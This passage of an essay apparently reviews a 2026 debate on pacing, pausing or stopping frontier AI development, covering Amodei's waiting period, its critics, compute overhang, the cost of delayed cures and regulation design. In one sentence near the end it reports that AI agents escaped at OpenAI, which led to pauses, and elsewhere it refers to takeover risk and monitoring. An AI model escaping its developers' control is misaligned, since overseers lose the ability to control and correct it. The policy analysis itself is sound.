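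He believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if it comes before models reach critical levels of capability and companies use it to work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. A speed limit alone guarantees neither condition, and a company could use the extra time to prepare its next training run instead.

Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts more than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The complaint matters because a year or two is enough only if careful work can solve the remaining problems in that time. Some of these problems have gone unsolved for a long time. In 2025, Amodei compared the goal of research into models' inner workings to a highly precise MRI scan. He admitted that this goal had often felt very distant, and warned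 that AI as a whole was further ahead than this research. Nobody knows how long it will take to find a substitute for chain-of-thought monitoring.

Other preparations have more predictable schedules. IFP, the Washington think tank, wants the government to strengthen defences against cyberattacks and engineered viruses, and to build a data centre whose use outsiders can fully verify. A year would allow real progress on both even if alignment research produced nothing. Larsen and Dean think their cap on research compute might gain a year, which would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They would use that year to put a more lasting policy in place, such as an international agreement.

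There is also a case for slowing down that doesn't depend on any technical result. *We Should Slow Down* (2026) warns that enormous technological change in a very short period could strain social institutions that are already fragile. Amodei also wants more time for public deliberation. But people often start adapting to a technology only when it arrives, so a delay before release may help them less than a delay between releases.

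### When AI speeds up safety research too

AI that can do research on capabilities can also do research on safety, and *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, which an Anthropic employee wrote in a personal capacity, predicts that automated alignment research will help a lot. Extra time might then seem unnecessary, but people still need enough time at each stage of development to make sure that the AI systems they build next will be safe.

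Suppose a gain in capability now takes a year of research, and the safety work for the resulting model, done in parallel, also takes a year. If AI makes capabilities research ten times faster, the same gain takes about 37 days. If AI also speeds up all the safety work tenfold, both still finish together, and a speed limit doesn't help. But if 20% of the safety work must still be done at human speed, that part takes 73 days. The other 80% takes another 29 days, so the safety work finishes about 66 days after the capabilities research.

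| Share of safety work that stays at human speed | Delay needed per gain, if AI speeds up the rest tenfold |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| 5% | 16 days |
| 20% | 66 days |
| 50% | 164 days |

Further acceleration hardly changes these delays. With a 20% human share, the delay cannot exceed 73 days, however fast AI becomes. This is an argument for a fixed waiting period of roughly the length Amodei suggests, though nobody has measured the human share. That share probably includes reviewing results that no automatic test can score, running trials on people or in laboratories, and deciding what risk is acceptable.

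The example also assumes that companies will keep dividing AI labour as evenly as they do now. If they put most of the new labour into capabilities, safety work will fall behind even if AI is equally good at both. The quality of the work is also a problem. Anthropic's agents did far better than people on a safety problem with a clear measure of success, but the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to larger models. A company that cannot tell whether its AI systems are trustworthy also has little basis for trusting their safety research. Lifland calls the companies' plans for this work "nebulous" and doubts that, even with AI's help, they will know with high confidence how to align a superintelligent system within a year or two.

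### Pacing, pausing or stopping

Lifland concludes that people need many years, so he would pause first and negotiate with China afterwards. Häggström thinks Anthropic's 14-day waiting period would slow progress very little. In his metaphor, Amodei is driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and originally slowed from 90 km/h to 50. After reading about the waiting period, Häggström changed the 50 to 85. He calculates that if six more generations of Claude lead to a system that Anthropic can no longer stop, the six waits would delay it by 84 days. That estimate is generous, because it assumes that nothing progresses during the waits, and the AI Futures Project's simulated delays for the same rule are only two to four weeks.

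Häggström's main objection is moral. He thinks that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid it, whatever their competitors do. He therefore wants companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness (SURA). Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin defend this position, and the blogger Scott Alexander opposes it.

The principle is hard to reject, but it does not settle what Anthropic should do. If Anthropic stopped and OpenAI carried on, the catastrophe would be delayed only to the extent that Anthropic's work had been speeding up everyone else. Stopping might have a larger effect on governments, which could take a company much more seriously if it gave up its business than if it wrote an essay, though both effects are hard to estimate.

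Apart from his worry about authoritarian states, Amodei rejects a pause because the benefits of AI are great and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that well-directed AI systems will probably be among the best defences against carelessly built ones, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. So he and Häggström may agree more about the duty to stop than about how likely disaster is.

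Amodei's gold mine is a point in favour of a pause, since researchers could keep studying current models while nobody trained new ones. But some faults appear only in more capable models. If researchers had paused before GPT-6 Astra, they would have had little chance to learn how much mathematics a model can do without writing down its reasoning. A pause suits problems that are already visible, while pacing gives researchers a series of slightly more capable models to test their solutions on.

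The timing of a slowdown also matters. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists the objection that safety work is most useful just before someone builds a dangerous system. AI labour strengthens this objection, because if AI makes safety research ten times faster, one month of delay at that point would allow as much safety research as ten months now.

CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, thinks Anthropic is in effect planning to race to the most capable AI it can control, use its lead to do alignment research, and then continue. CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month. Even if help made the research ten times faster, that would allow less than ten months of safety work at today's pace, which is short of the year or two Amodei wants. A legal limit on everyone would remove the need for a lead. The limit would have to be in place before it was needed, which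 is a good reason to start earlier than the ideal date.

### The cost of delayed benefits

Some people oppose pacing altogether, including Kumar (2026) in *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier*. The most serious drawback of pacing is that people may die of diseases that faster progress would have cured. This is personal for Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still wants to slow down, even though he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

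About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent half of these deaths, and a speed limit postponed this by a year. The delay would result in 30 million additional deaths, whereas a catastrophe that killed everyone would result in about 8.3 billion. If we count only people now alive and weigh every life equally, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of such a catastrophe by more than about 0.36 percentage points.

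If someone puts that chance at 10%, the extra year is justified even if it removes only about a twenty-eighth of the risk, but at 0.1%, removing the risk completely would not justify the year on these grounds. Most of the disagreement over whether to delay is therefore about the size of the risk. The reduction needed to justify the year is smaller for people who also count future generations and larger for those who think the likely disasters would fall well short of killing everyone.

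The 30 million figure is probably too high for most speed limits, because medicine has its own bottlenecks, such as patient trials and drug manufacturing. Existing models can also do much more than people have used them for. Under IFP's approach, a company that had to reduce its riskiest research could move the staff and chips to applications like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. A limit on research could then make some benefits arrive sooner. This argument does not work for a ban on releasing new models, and it is weaker if the cures require abilities that no current model has.

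### Chips that pile up during a slowdown

A slowdown could also make later progress more abrupt if companies stop training models but keep buying chips, because they would have much more compute when training resumes. Compute is growing 2.6-fold a year, so after a two-year pause a company would have 6.8 times as much. Based on Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of the effect of extra compute, this increase alone would raise the next model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 12 points, compared with the 16 points that Anthropic's models gained over more than a year.

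AI Impacts also lists the opposite argument, that speeding up now might slow progress later. If companies already use every chip they can get, they have no spare chips for a sudden jump in progress.

But the pause in this example does not make dangerous models arrive sooner. Without it, the company would have had the same chips on the same date and two more years of experience using them. The pause does remove the intermediate models that people could have learned from. Regulators could restore some of these by requiring companies to resume in steps, for example with three generations that each use about 1.9 times as much compute as the last. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they expected a long pause. A less obvious drawback of a rule that moves chips to customers is that the company could use the extra revenue to buy more chips.

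Compute can build up even without a slowdown. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, written around the start of 2026, warned of a "capabilities overhang" because companies were about to open far larger data centres just as they began to use automated researchers. Faster progress is therefore not necessarily smoother. The objection that slowing down lets compute build up is strong against a sudden, complete pause with no plan for ending it, but much weaker against gradual limits.

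### Careless rivals and favoured companies

Voluntary slowdowns put the developers who take the risk most seriously at a disadvantage. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that a company promise not to advance faster than it safely can, unless it would fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. A promise without this exception might give the worst developer the lead, but the exception could allow two companies that each considered the other reckless to keep racing.

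A law that covers every large developer solves most of this problem within one country, but not the problem of China. The law has to define developers by something like spending or compute, because if it covered only companies that say they are trying to build superhuman AI, a rival could avoid it by describing the same research as work on software tools.

Such a law also gives officials power over a very valuable industry, and they could use that power to help a favoured company. A fixed rule leaves less room for this than case-by-case judgements, such as whether to lengthen Amodei's waiting period or block a model. Amodei hopes that a well-defined process would prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, but Lifland thinks contested judgements are unavoidable. A rule strict enough to prevent abuse may also prevent officials from adjusting it in an emergency.

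Power could also become concentrated without a speed limit. IFP warns that automated research could widen the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it sells, which would give the company a large economic advantage or an edge in cyberattacks and persuasion. A speed limit's effect on this gap depends on what it delays. If a company must wait before using a new model in its own research, the public can have the model in the meantime. If the company must delay public release instead, only the company can use its best model during the delay.

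### Preparing to slow down

In August 2026, IFP recommended 23 measures to prepare for automated research, though it did not think current automation justified moving resources away from such research. It wanted measures that would be cheap or useful even if the danger never materialised, and that would not put careful companies at a disadvantage. One is a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, which could then place staff inside the companies. IFP also worries that without a plan, politicians would respond to a frightening event with a crude measure such as a ban on data centres.

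This is the easiest position to defend, and even people who think an intelligence explosion is unlikely could accept most of it. Its weakness is that preparation also takes time. IFP itself asks how long policymakers would have to decide if capabilities keep growing exponentially, and someone who expects full automation in 2027 would think they have too little time.

Leicht separates pacing from safety regulation. A person could support strict safety standards without limiting speed, or limit speed with few other rules to give defenders and legislators time to react. He distinguishes limits on inputs (such as compute), safety gates, and direct limits on how much progress companies may make at a time, and would combine them in sequence. His argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion, because oversight is already failing if a new model arrives before Congress can pass a bill about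 the last one, or if several arrive between two quarterly safety reports.

Leicht thinks American politicians may soon act whether or not China agrees, and might shut down a company or two if they have no better plan. He suggests that people who want fast progress should support pacing, because their worst case is a crackdown that comes close to nationalising the industry. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) puts the idea as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapting a military saying that rushing causes mistakes that lose more time than it saves. OpenAI's two pauses, which followed its agents' escapes, lasted about 25 days in total, and better monitoring beforehand might well have delayed work less. But this argument justifies only slowdowns shorter than the disruptions they prevent, so it supports a brief waiting period much better than the many years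 that Lifland wants.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Many opponents of pacing may want roughly the speed that its supporters would allow. *The Pacing of the Frontier* makes this point about critics of the employees' letter. The progress these critics call "fast" is very fast by historical standards but much slower than what many of the letter's supporters expect. IFP likewise thinks that deliberately paced progress could be much faster than today's.

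*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes cases where automated researchers raise the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency by a fifth, double it, or multiply it by ten, though it calls the tenfold case unlikely. A law limiting the gain to twice today's would change nothing in the first two cases and would reduce the gain in the third to a fifth of what it would otherwise be. People who disagree about which case is coming could still agree on the limit, because those who expect no intelligence explosion would expect it to affect them little.

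Whether the outside world already limits how fast AI can progress is also a factual question. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, two people who disagree about this look for observations that would distinguish their views, such as how well skills learned in one area transfer to another. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that the safety debate should focus on preventing an explosion. He has a point, since a model could also become dangerous through ordinary progress, which a rule that only prevented an explosion would not address.

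Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. People differ on how much weight to give people who do not yet exist compared with patients who are ill now, and on whether it would be worse for an authoritarian government to control powerful AI or for everyone to run a somewhat higher risk of losing control of it. They also differ on whether a company may expose the public to a risk of death the public has not accepted, even if the company believes the expected benefits are larger. Amodei's view that society must have a say partly answers this last question, and it would be a reason to slow down even if the extra time produced no safety research.
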